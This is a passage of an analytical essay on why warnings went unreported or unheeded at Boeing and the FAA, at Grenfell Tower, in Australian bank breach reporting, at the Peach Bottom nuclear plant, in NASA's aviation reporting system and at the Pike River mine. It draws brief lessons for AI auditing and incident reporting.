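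Boeing told the FAA that MCAS existed, and some of its documents called the system new. But the minutes of a Boeing meeting in June 2013 record a warning that emphasising that it was new might have "a greater certification and training impact". The employees agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, and an authorised representative approved the plan. Boeing later told the committee that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes show that this decision applied to internal use.

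Boeing had a strong financial motive to ensure that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said the rules did not require it to share the documents.

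Representatives raised concerns inside Boeing. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments but concluded that there was "No real requirement violation", and the FAA never heard about the question. Both later crashes involved a faulty sensor and repeated activation of MCAS.

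On 30 March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority to move the stabiliser at low speeds. One of them, the chief project engineer, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. It is unclear whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request.

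The FAA officials who agreed to this worked in the group that set pilot training requirements, and they did not know about the redesign. The office overseeing Boeing did not know either, because Boeing had not updated the relevant certification plans. FAA test pilots in a third office knew because they had taken part in flights affected by the change, but their office did not tell the other two, which found out only after the Lion Air crash.

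The review by aviation authorities concluded that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required a formal paper on it, which would probably have exposed the danger. The FAA's handling of an earlier Boeing aircraft, the 787, gives some reason to doubt this. A former FAA engineer testified that a colleague had proposed a steel container for the plane's lithium batteries in case they caught fire. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided against one. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s overheated, producing smoke and fire. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

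### Pressure on the people doing the checking

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee got the results from a whistleblower. Two former leaders of the MAX programme told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

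These figures cannot show that anyone approved an unsafe design under pressure, and people who feel pressured may be more likely to answer a survey about it. But the FAA depended on the representatives to report problems, and more than a quarter of those who answered were nervous about reporting pressure. The FAA could remove a representative who put the company's interests first, but it seldom removed designees of any kind. In one case, more than three years passed between the first concerns about a designee and the decision not to renew the person's appointment.

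The FAA's own staff had similar complaints about their managers. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 49% of respondents on the aviation safety side believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 56% of those in aircraft certification thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to arriving at "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff replied, and the crashes may have made them more critical.

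### The risk estimate between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA learned much of what it had missed. In December 2018, Boeing told the agency that it had not redone its analysis of possible failures after the 2016 redesign. Boeing had also never tested in a simulator how a combination of failures leading to unintended activation would affect pilots. The FAA did not consider any of this a breach of its rules.

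That same month the FAA itself estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

There was a case for letting the aircraft fly until the fix was ready. In late November Boeing officials had told American Airlines pilots that it might take about six weeks. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 40 years of flying, the chance of one in any six weeks would be about 4%. The immediate risk should have been lower, because airlines had received only a small part of the eventual fleet. The FAA had also warned pilots by emergency directive, and the day before the Lion Air crash another crew had saved the same aircraft by cutting power to the stabiliser.

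Spread evenly, the estimated 15 crashes over 40 years would be one every 32 months. The first came only 17 months after the MAX entered service, when at most a few hundred aircraft were flying, which suggested that the near-term risk was higher than the estimate implied. The emergency directive did not mention MCAS because the FAA had deleted the reference from its draft. The crew that saved the aircraft had help from a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit. After six weeks without a fix, the argument for a short wait no longer applied.

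The FAA repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify a grounding. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. Nine months later, Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the December estimate, so the estimate may have had little influence on the people making the decision.

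Boeing said in response to the House report that it had "learned many hard lessons as a company", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

### Combustible cladding before Grenfell

The FAA was clearly responsible for the safety of the MAX, though it had delegated most of the work. Responsibility for cladding in England was much more divided. Manufacturers had laboratories test their products, certifiers described the products in documents that architects relied on, building inspectors approved individual projects, and a government department wrote the guidance.

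On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats, spread up the outside of the building. It killed 72 people, as Building's *Construction’s day of reckoning as Grenfell Inquiry finds severe failings across industry* reports. The fire spread so fast mainly because of the cladding, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that acted as fuel, between thin sheets of aluminium. Foam insulation behind the panels made the fire worse.

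The department had evidence of the danger long before this. In 1991 a fire climbed the cladding of Knowsley Heights, a tower block near Liverpool. In 1999 another spread up the outside of Garnock Court, in Scotland, and killed a resident. A committee of MPs then recommended that cladding on tall buildings should either be non-combustible or pass a full-scale fire test.

In 2001, panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in one of the tests the department had commissioned from the Building Research Establishment (BRE). The department did not publish the result or tighten its guidance, which continued to accept panels rated "Class 0", a grade based on small-scale tests.

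A fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people in 2009. The coroner asked the department in 2013 to review its guidance, but it had still not published a revision when Grenfell Tower burned. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the department was well aware of the risks of combustible cladding by 2016. The department had given a relatively junior official too much responsibility for the subject, at a time when ministers wanted fewer regulations.

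Arconic, which made Grenfell's panels, knew from its tests in 2004 and 2005 that the panels burned far worse when folded into box-like "cassettes", the form used on the tower, than when riveted flat. The inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed this from the market. In a statement quoted by The Independent, the company denied having misled "any certification body, customer, or the public".

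The British Board of Agrément (BBA), which certifies building products for a fee, issued a certificate for the panels in 2008. Arconic had not given it the poor fire-test result for the cassette form, and the certificate did not distinguish that form from the riveted one. Arconic later failed to answer the BBA's requests for newer information. The BBA could have withdrawn the certificate but left it in force, so it was partly responsible for what it did not know.

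Most of the tower's insulation came from another company, Celotex. In 2014 Celotex had BRE test a wall containing its insulation, with fire-resistant boards added. The test report did not mention the boards, so buyers could not tell that the boards had helped the wall pass. The Independent reports that the inquiry called this part of "a dishonest scheme" and found that BRE had been complicit.

Like financial auditors, BRE and the BBA depended for business on the companies they judged. BRE had been the national centre for building science until the government privatised it in 1997. Inside Housing reports that the inquiry found BRE had "sacrificed rigorous application of principle to its commercial interests" and the BBA had an "ingrained willingness to accommodate customers".

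The council's building inspectors might have stopped the cladding from going up, but they too failed to examine the design properly. Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024) quotes the inquiry's chair, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, as saying that those responsible had contributed "in most cases through incompetence but in some cases through dishonesty and greed".

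### Not knowing, not acting and not telling

It is easy to describe both disasters as a failure of "oversight", but the people involved failed in different ways.

| Who | What they knew | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| FAA office overseeing Boeing | Unaware of the MCAS redesign until after the first crash | Did not know |
| BBA | Unaware of the bad cassette test when it certified the panels in 2008 | Did not know |
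| FAA | Estimated 15 more crashes in December 2018 | Knew and did not act |
| Boeing's authorised representatives | Knew of the 10-second simulator test from 2015 | Knew and did not tell |
| FAA test pilots' office | Knew of the MCAS redesign in 2016 | Knew and did not tell |
| Arconic | Knew of the cassette tests from 2005 | Knew and did not tell |
| UK government department | Knew of the 2001 cladding test | Knew, and neither acted nor told |

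A duty to disclose test results would have helped the FAA office and the BBA. It would have done little for the British department, because the department had commissioned the crucial test itself. The department could have changed its own guidance, or at least published the result so that architects and fire brigades could draw their own conclusions. The FAA's failure to act resembles ASIC's over the Commonwealth Bank.

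The department had clear knowledge of the problem at least 16 years before the Grenfell fire and did not disclose it in that time. The inquiry published its full findings seven years after the fire. Pilots and the public learned about MCAS in November 2018, 20 months after the FAA certified the MAX, and the FAA grounded the aircraft four months later. Boeing's failure came to light sooner because an aircraft crashed sooner, so the shorter delay isn't evidence that aviation regulators were more alert.

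### When regulators find problems first

Regulators are better at finding failures when they can inspect something themselves. From 2010 the FAA found 193 cases of faulty wiring on Boeing's 787, and further inspections found 149 more, along with fuel leaks. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company, over problems ranging from badly shaped fasteners to subcontractors who falsified certification records. An inspector can see a badly installed wire, but the danger of MCAS was much harder to find without Boeing's test data because it lay in the software and in assumptions about how quickly pilots would react.

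Access to the factory and the power to open a case made these discoveries possible, but the penalties were weak. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 were more than $80 billion. *The Washington Post* reported that by mid-2019 Boeing had missed some of its obligations and the FAA had not collected any of the extra money.

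Refusing approval gives a regulator more leverage, because every week of delay costs the company money. California's regulator used this to get an explanation from Volkswagen. The FAA could have refused to approve the MAX before March 2017, but it did not know enough to do so. By early 2019 it was questioning Boeing's proposal that pilots learn about MCAS only from printed material. On 1 March it warned Boeing that this might not be enough, but the aircraft were already carrying passengers, and the second crash happened nine days later.

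A regulator that was less involved in the original approval may also find it easier to act. The foreign authorities that grounded the MAX first had not certified it in as much detail as the FAA, so they had less of their own work to disown, though they probably also had less information. This supports having more than one regulator, even though divided responsibility did so much damage in the Grenfell case. The aviation case differs mainly because each authority could ground the aircraft in its own airspace without waiting for the others.

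### Reforms after the two disasters

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that move the flight controls without direct input from the pilot. The FAA must approve individual representatives, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not removed opportunities for retaliation against representatives, because managers could still affect their pay.

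A month earlier a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, limited Boeing's production and sent more inspectors to its factories. It responded much faster than in 2018, but again it was reacting to an accident. The FAA had already taken back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting the company issue these certificates again in alternate weeks.

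Britain banned combustible cladding on new residential towers in 2018. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a Building Safety Regulator, which must approve work on high-rise homes before it starts. Builders of these homes can no longer choose their own inspectors. The regulator soon had trouble finding enough specialists, and many approvals took months longer than the law intended.

The Grenfell inquiry recommended a single construction regulator answering to one minister, as Building reports. The government accepted the recommendation in 2025 but refused to let the new regulator test and certify products, arguing that this would create a new conflict of interest. The argument has some merit, since a regulator that had certified a dangerous panel would have a reason to defend it. But under the government's decision, manufacturers still pay the bodies that certify their products.

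## Firms and industry bodies that find their own failures

Inquiries rarely cover the failures that firms find and correct themselves, but some data on these failures exist for Australian finance. Financial firms there must report their own serious breaches of the law to the regulator, ASIC, which has measured how long they take.

### How long Australian financial firms took

ASIC's *Review of selected financial services groups' compliance with the breach reporting obligation* (2018) covered 12 financial groups, including Australia's four largest banks. Between 2014 and 2017, companies in these groups filed 715 reports of significant breaches, such as wrong fees, faulty disclosure documents and bad advice. Companies in the same group sometimes reported the same breach, so the reports cover 512 separate breaches. ASIC asked the firms when each breach began and when they identified it, started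 to investigate, told ASIC and paid customers back.

| Stage | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the breach to identification | 1,517 days | 925 days |
| Identification to start of investigation | 28 days | 0 days |
| Start of investigation to report to ASIC | 128 days | 69 days |
| End of investigation to first payment to customers | 226 days | 201 days |
| Start of the breach to first payment to customers | 2,145 days | 1,525 days |

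On average, ASIC learned of a breach about 1,673 days after it began, and about 90% of that time passed before anyone identified it. More than a third of the breaches with usable dates went unidentified for over four years. The averages exclude another 29 breaches, which may include some of the oldest, because the firm could not work out when they began. The four big banks took 1,726 days on average to identify a breach, compared with 995 at the other groups. Complicated products and old computer systems probably explain part of the difference. For example, one wrongly collected fee involved accounts on seven separate systems.

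ASIC counted a breach as identified only when the firm recognised it as an incident, so firms already had signs of a problem during some of this delay. One company's accounts did not reconcile for about eight years before it paid for a project to find out why. It cut that project short and did the same with another two years later. Twelve years after the discrepancies began, it concluded that it had a breach to report. Employees may also have kept quiet about problems they had noticed. In one group's own survey, only 53% of staff felt comfortable speaking out about risks in 2015, rising to 70% a year later.

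The delays were expensive for customers. Breaches that lasted more than four years cost each affected customer an average of $139, compared with $74 for shorter ones. Across all breaches that caused a financial loss, nearly five million customers lost about $497 million.

Staff in the business unit concerned identified 331 of the 715 breaches, and internal audit or compliance departments 164. Customer complaints accounted for 67, ASIC itself for 15 and a whistleblower for one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust AI companies "checking their own homework" because of how this has gone in other industries. The Australian firms are a partial counterexample, since their own people found most of the breaches in the sample, but they were slow. The sample also makes them look better than they were, because it includes only breaches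 that firms chose to report and leaves out any they missed, hid or judged too minor to mention.

### A deadline that starts with knowledge

At the time of the review, a firm had to report a significant breach within ten business days of becoming aware of it. Firms missed this deadline in 110 of the 715 cases, and National Australia Bank (NAB) was responsible for 84 of those. According to ASIC, three-quarters of the late reports were one to five days late. Most reports were therefore on time, even though the average breach had gone unidentified for more than four years.

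Senior lawyers had advised ASIC in 2015 that the ten days began only when the responsible officer knew both that a breach had occurred and that it was significant. Knowing the facts that made it significant was not enough. One firm discovered that it was failing to honour price quotes, waited two years before investigating, and then spent four months on the investigation and legal advice before telling ASIC. The breach continued throughout. A firm could do this without missing the deadline if the responsible officer reached a conclusion late enough. ASIC had successfully enforced the rule only once, and the maximum fine for a company was $52,500.

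The royal commission led by Kenneth Hayne examined late reporting in 2018. Counsel assisting told him he could find that several firms had broken the law, according to The New Daily's *1726 days* (2018). In his final report, Hayne supported a government taskforce's proposals for an objective test of significance, higher penalties and a 30-day limit, even if the firm was still investigating. He agreed that regulators should encourage co-operation, but added that a proper report on time "is what the law requires". He also wanted ASIC to publish each firm's figures under its name.

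A new reporting regime took effect on 1 October 2021, according to ASIC (2022). A limit of 30 days from the start of an investigation would have made a real difference to the reporting stage, since only about a quarter of the earlier reports would have met it. But it can do little about the longest delay, which is the time before a firm identifies the breach. Even if every firm had told ASIC on the day it identified a breach, the average breach would have reached ASIC only 156 days sooner, which is less than a tenth of the total delay. New laws that set deadlines for AI developers to report incidents have the same weakness, because those deadlines also start when the developer learns of the incident.

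Firms can also fix late reporting much faster than slow detection. NAB said in September 2018 that it had filed all its reports that year on time. Yet iTnews' *Royal Commission scorns banks' compliance tools* reports that the bank had told Hayne it kept no central record of its own breaches and would have to search many sources, including five complaints databases.

Publishing firms' figures by name could mislead readers who looked only at lateness or the number of breaches. A bank that reports small breaches will look worse than one that decides they don't count. NAB reported 121 breaches that cost customers money, with a median loss of about $207,000, while Westpac reported 19, with a median of about $1.4 million. Westpac may have had fewer problems, but ASIC thought the gap suggested that the banks applied the word "significant" differently.

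To speed up detection, Hayne proposed making one senior executive at each bank responsible for its products, from designing them to compensating customers. He had found that errors persisted partly because nobody oversaw the whole process, and partly because customers could not check what they had paid from the statements they were sent. Banks could also be slow to correct the errors they found. ANZ first identified one set of failures in 2003 and was still far from finished compensating customers in March 2018.

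### Peer inspection at Peach Bottom

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a US nuclear power station belongs to it. INPO's inspection teams include staff from other members' plants. They rate each station on a scale where 5 is the worst, and discuss their findings privately with the company's senior executives.

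Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania station, shows what this system can detect and miss. The fullest account is a January 1988 letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant. Austin (1988), writing for the company, forwarded the letter to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues".

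In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining. They told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and that the plant's managers feared their superiors would overrule them if they tried. A year later INPO inspected again, earlier than normal, and gave the plant its lowest rating. Pate wrote that standards were "unacceptably low", then sent a special letter because the executives had been so defensive. He also met them privately in April 1986 after operators mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. That October INPO found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

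INPO had therefore identified the problems in the plant's culture more than two years before the scandal. But Pate's list of its earlier warnings doesn't mention operators sleeping. The nearest sign was that inspectors had caught several junior workers reading unauthorised material, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *Peach Bottom chronology*.

Engineers from General Electric revealed the sleeping. Philadelphia Electric had hired six of them in late 1986 to work alongside the operators and make the control room more professional. They told the company's management what they had seen, and when nothing changed, they went to the NRC.

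The NRC's regional office received the information on 24 March 1987, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Investigators interviewed witnesses over the weekend, and on 31 March the NRC ordered the company to shut down the one reactor still running. The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. Witnesses later described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

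INPO probably missed all this because its teams made planned visits, when operators had reason to stay awake, whereas the engineers worked ordinary shifts. The NRC needed a tip to find out, even though it had inspectors based at American nuclear plants.

### What the shutdown order added

INPO had urged the company to change for more than two years with little effect, while the NRC stopped the reactor within a week of the tip. INPO had no power to close the plant, but this does not fully explain the difference, because the NRC had that power throughout. The NRC had criticised the company's management in June 1986 in terms much like INPO's, and its chairman had met the chief executive that November. Until the tip, however, it lacked a specific allegation that investigators could check in a few days. Stello (1988) notes in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*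 that the NRC validated the information before issuing the order.

The order gave the company a strong reason to listen, because it could not restart the plant without the NRC's approval. But in its first recovery plan, in August 1987, the company still put most of the blame on the operators. Pate warned a committee of the board that improvements would not last unless the head office changed too. In September the NRC also refused to accept that the problems were confined to the plant. That month INPO inspected again, found many of the same faults and returned the plant to the lowest rating.

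INPO still had trouble getting information from its member. In December the company refused to let it see the internal investigation files on the sleeping. Pate argued that a safety organisation had an "inherent right to know", and after a long telephone call the company let one INPO manager read the files at its headquarters. Like the Press Complaints Commission with newspapers, INPO could not compel the company to produce documents, but it did ask for them.

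Pate then bypassed the executives and wrote to the board. INPO asked the company to send copies of the letter to the NRC, the plant's other owners and its insurer. The insurer already received INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover, so INPO had some leverage besides persuasion.

In 1988 the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million and announced fines for 33 present or former operators, the first it had imposed on individual operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. By March 1989 the company had replaced managers at every level up to the chief executive, and about half the new managers came from outside. The NRC allowed the plant to restart two years after closing it. In February 2008 the NRC issued a finding over sleeping security guards at Peach Bottom, but neither fined the operator nor closed the plant, according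 to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*.

### Confidential reports in aviation

INPO relies on inspectors to see problems, whereas the Aviation Safety Reporting System asks the people who make or witness mistakes to describe them. The system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

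The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA knows aviation well but has no power to punish pilots. Its analysts read each report and may call the sender for details. They then return the part of the form with the sender's name and remove other identifying information before anything enters the public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it.

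The reports bring legal protection as well as anonymity. FAA regulations bar the agency from using them to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, the pilot can still avoid a fine or suspension by proving that they sent NASA a report within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and the pilot had no other proven violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

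Such reports are useful for revealing that a hazard exists and explaining how a competent crew came to misread a chart or mishear an instruction. They can't show how common the hazard is, because reporting is voluntary, NASA does not verify most accounts, and nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. A rise in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report. The immunity also distorts the sample, since pilots have most to gain from reporting mistakes that the FAA might discover anyway.

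Collecting warnings also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash in March 2019, *The Dallas Morning News* found several pilots' complaints about the aircraft in the database. In one, from November 2018, a pilot called the flight manual badly inadequate. In two others, pilots described the nose dropping unexpectedly soon after take-off with the autopilot on. The software that caused the crashes does not operate when the autopilot is on, so an analyst could reasonably have treated these two as a different problem. The simulator test that showed the real danger was in Boeing's files, which airline pilots could not see.

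### Causes or coincidences

American nuclear plants and airlines have become much safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to tell how much these two systems contributed. Equipment, training and regulation improved over the same period, and neither system has a comparison group, because every US nuclear operator belongs to INPO and any American pilot can report to NASA. The best available test is to look at cases where the conditions that might explain the systems' success were missing, and at cases where they were present but self-regulation still failed.

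A meltdown at one nuclear plant can turn the public and the regulator against every operator. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Pate had the same concern when he described the operators' conduct as "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The companies had always faced this risk, but they founded INPO only after Three Mile Island had made it obvious. British newspapers also stood to suffer from phone hacking at other papers, and most of them ignored it. Shared risk probably helps explain why nuclear companies accept inspection by their rivals, although INPO still gave its early warnings about Peach Bottom in private. Pilots have a more direct interest in safety because they are on the aircraft, whereas bankers and newspaper editors are not physically endangered by their own mistakes.

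The case for having a neutral party receive reports rests mainly on aviation. The FAA's 1975 programme had also offered some immunity, so the main change a year later was who received the reports. Neutrality is therefore a likely cause of pilots' willingness to report, but the size of its effect can't be determined without good figures for the earlier programme. INPO is not neutral in this way, because the companies it inspects fund it. The General Electric engineers took their complaint to the regulator.

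Protection matters most when people are reporting their own mistakes. A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude has a reason to stay silent, and immunity removes much of it. The engineers at Peach Bottom were reporting other people, and they had a different kind of protection because they worked for General Electric. Philadelphia Electric could end their contract but could not dismiss them from their jobs. Australian firms offered their staff little encouragement. Employees received formal recognition or a reward for only nine of the 331 breaches that business staff identified.

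The best-supported way to get failures corrected is to have a regulator that can act. Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO for years and replaced its leadership only after the NRC closed the plant. ASIC, which had a small maximum fine and a rule it could hardly enforce, had much less influence over how quickly banks reported. But the threat of punishment can also discourage people from looking for problems or admitting to them, which is why the FAA stopped receiving pilots' reports itself. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA collect the reports while the FAA keeps the power to ground aircraft.

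## Why warnings were not acted on

The FAA had evidence of the danger from its own work before the second 737 MAX crash, as did the British government before the Grenfell fire, but neither acted on it in time. The best-known explanations of such cases come from sociologists, who worked largely from inquiry reports.

### Turner and the incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner treated inquiry reports as data about organisations. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared the inquiries into three disasters: the slide of a colliery waste tip onto a school at Aberfan in Wales, a collision between a train and a huge road transporter at Hixon in England, and a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man. For his 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, he extended the method to 84 British accident reports from about a decade.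 He split the reports into separate events and errors, labelled them, and looked for labels that recurred.

Organisations repeatedly held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous and dismissed complaints from outsiders, who they assumed did not understand the work. Real but less serious hazards, which Turner called decoys, drew attention away from the fatal one. At Hixon, the transporter's crew worried about overhead electric cables, but the fatal hazard was the automatic crossing, which gave such a slow vehicle far too little time to cross.

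Turner called the time before a disaster its incubation period. During this period, events accumulate that contradict what people believe about a hazard and how to avoid it, but nobody notices them or sees what they have in common. According to *Disaster Incubation*, an essay on Turner's book, he blamed an interaction between how people think and how they organise their work. The period ends with an event too large to explain away. Some people know more about the risks than others, which raises the question of who is surprised by that event. *A incubação dos desastres*, a set of Brazilian lecture slides, takes this question from the book's later edition.

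### Vaughan and the normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why engineers would keep accepting a danger sign they had recognised. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it.

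The design did not allow for any gas damage to the rings. When engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they ran tests, concluded that the rings had margin to spare, and accepted the risk. Later flights came back with worse damage, which the engineers judged against what earlier flights had survived instead of against the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which each tolerated departure becomes the standard for judging the next. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer advised against flying in unusually cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Vaughan did not think anyone had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives, because flying with damaged rings had become normal and the people who approved it were following the rules.

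She also described "structural secrecy". A large organisation divides up its work and therefore its knowledge. Each office passes on a summary, which unintentionally leaves out details that would alarm a specialist elsewhere. This happened among the FAA's offices with the 737 MAX's software.

These explanations should leave different evidence. If people normalised a danger, somebody should have looked at it and decided it was acceptable. If the information was scattered, there should be signals that nobody put together. A third possible explanation, which Vaughan rejected for *Challenger*, is that managers understood the risk and took it to make money. New Zealand's royal commission on the Pike River mine had enough of the company's internal records to compare all three.

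### Methane at Pike River

The Pike River coal mine lay in the mountains of New Zealand's West Coast, at the end of a single tunnel 2.3 kilometres long. At 3:45pm on 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the mine and killed 29 men. Two men who were in the tunnel escaped.

Coal gives off methane when miners cut it, and the gas can explode when it makes up between 5% and 15% of the air. New Zealand's regulations required a mine to withdraw its workers at 2%. Pike River's deputies, who supervised each shift underground, recorded what their hand-held detectors showed. According to the *Commission's Report* (2012) of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, there were 21 reports of methane at explosive levels and 27 of lower but potentially dangerous levels in the 48 days before the explosion. The reports continued until the morning of the explosion. The detectors could not read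 above 5%, so nobody knows how high the worst concentrations were.

The mine also had fixed sensors, but only four measured the stale air on its way out. One did not work. Another, at the bottom of the ventilation shaft, had been broken for 11 weeks, and the one near the top could not read above 2.96% methane. Even so, the monitoring system logged four readings of 2.5% or more in the final 26 days. Other air dilutes methane before it reaches the top of the shaft, so the concentration underground must have been higher.

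### Who read the reports

Nobody at the Pike River mine had the job of analysing the deputies' reports. *What happened at Pike River*, by the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, describes a safety system that made no one person responsible for collecting information, assessing it and responding. Many witnesses said that nobody had drawn particular reports to their attention. In October 2010 the company had such a large backlog of uninvestigated incidents that it wrote them off.

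The Pike River mine's own plan called for a ventilation engineer, who would have been the natural person to read the warnings, but the company never appointed one. The site's general manager, Douglas White, covered the role on top of his other work. The plan gave the mine manager and the ventilation engineer more than 90 duties between them. In June 2010 a deputy named Dene Murphy wrote on an incident form, in capital letters, "Who is the mine ventilation engineer?" He threatened to write to the government's mines inspector if he had no answer within four days. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy recounts that White signed off the form 13 days later and noted that he had discussed the matter with Murphy.

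Some warnings did reach managers. In April 2010 one of the mine's underviewers, who rank above the deputies, emailed that the company should redesign its methane drainage because the gas "will show us no mercy". Consultants agreed that the drainage pipe needed an urgent upgrade. The company put the upgrade on hold and released the gas into the stale air leaving the mine, a practice that modern underground coal mines have abandoned.

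The most specific warning came on 30 October, when part of the roof fell in the cavity that mining had left behind and the rush of air knocked over a barrier that separated fresh air from stale. The deputy on duty measured more than 5% methane and reported the fall, with a sketch. At the weekly operations meeting, managers discussed the cost of repairing a machine and the loss of production. Stephen Ellis, the production manager, closed the report on 19 November, the day of the explosion. The form referred to an "extensive investigation", but the commission found no evidence of one beyond a five-sentence note. Another roof fall is one of the most likely sources of the methane that exploded, although nobody had been able to enter the mine to check when the commission reported.

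### Pressure to produce coal

Pike River Coal had predicted that it would mine more than a million tonnes a year by 2008. By November 2010 it had shipped 42,000 tonnes in total. It had no other mine, and it was borrowing and selling shares to keep going. It was counting on hydro mining, in which a high-pressure jet of water cuts the coal and releases a lot of methane.

In July 2010 the board offered staff a bonus of $13,000 each if they met targets for hydro mining and tunnelling by 3 September, with the amount falling every week after that. *Hydro mining*, by the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy, quotes an email in which the board's chair, John Dow, called the bonus worth paying "to retain short-term market credibility". Dow told the commission that the bonus was meant to make staff more careful, because they had been missing shifts and neglecting equipment, but the board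 did not consider how it might affect safety.

Hydro mining began on 19 September, two weeks before engineers started bringing the main ventilation fan into service. Masaoki Nishioka, a consultant with more than 40 years' experience of hydro mining, recommended stopping until the fan was running. But workers were trying hard to produce 1,000 tonnes by midnight on 24 September, when their bonus would drop below $10,000. Methane reached explosive levels twice in the days before that deadline. The company agreed to stop on 1 October, after the staff had earned the bonus. Hydro mining resumed once the fan was running, but the high methane readings continued.

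An insurance assessor, Jerry Wallace, complained in August that the company had not done formal risk assessments, though hydro mining was only a month away. The company completed two within ten days, but they relied on protections that did not exist, such as "dilution doors" to thin out a surge of methane, which the mine never had in working order. On 16 September White sent colleagues a list of unfinished tasks, including setting standards for installing gas monitors and regularly auditing the ventilation, and wrote that "none of these issues are show stoppers."

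### The inspectors and the board

Two inspectors from the Department of Labour covered every mine, quarry and tunnel in the country, including eight underground coal mines and 925 quarries. They arranged their visits in advance. They assumed that Pike River was a well-run company that obeyed the law, so they relied on agreements with its managers and set no deadlines.

In November 2008 Harry Bell, a former chief inspector of coal mines, telephoned the inspector Kevin Poynter. Bell had heard of ten methane ignitions in a fortnight. He wanted work to stop until the ventilation improved, and said he did not mind if the company learned he had complained. Poynter repeatedly asked the company for its records, and a manager eventually admitted to "a few ignitions on 4 shifts". But Poynter believed he could not intervene, because the regulations did not prescribe a method of ventilation. The commission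 thought he had misread them, because they required the company to take all practicable steps to supply fresh air, whatever method it chose.

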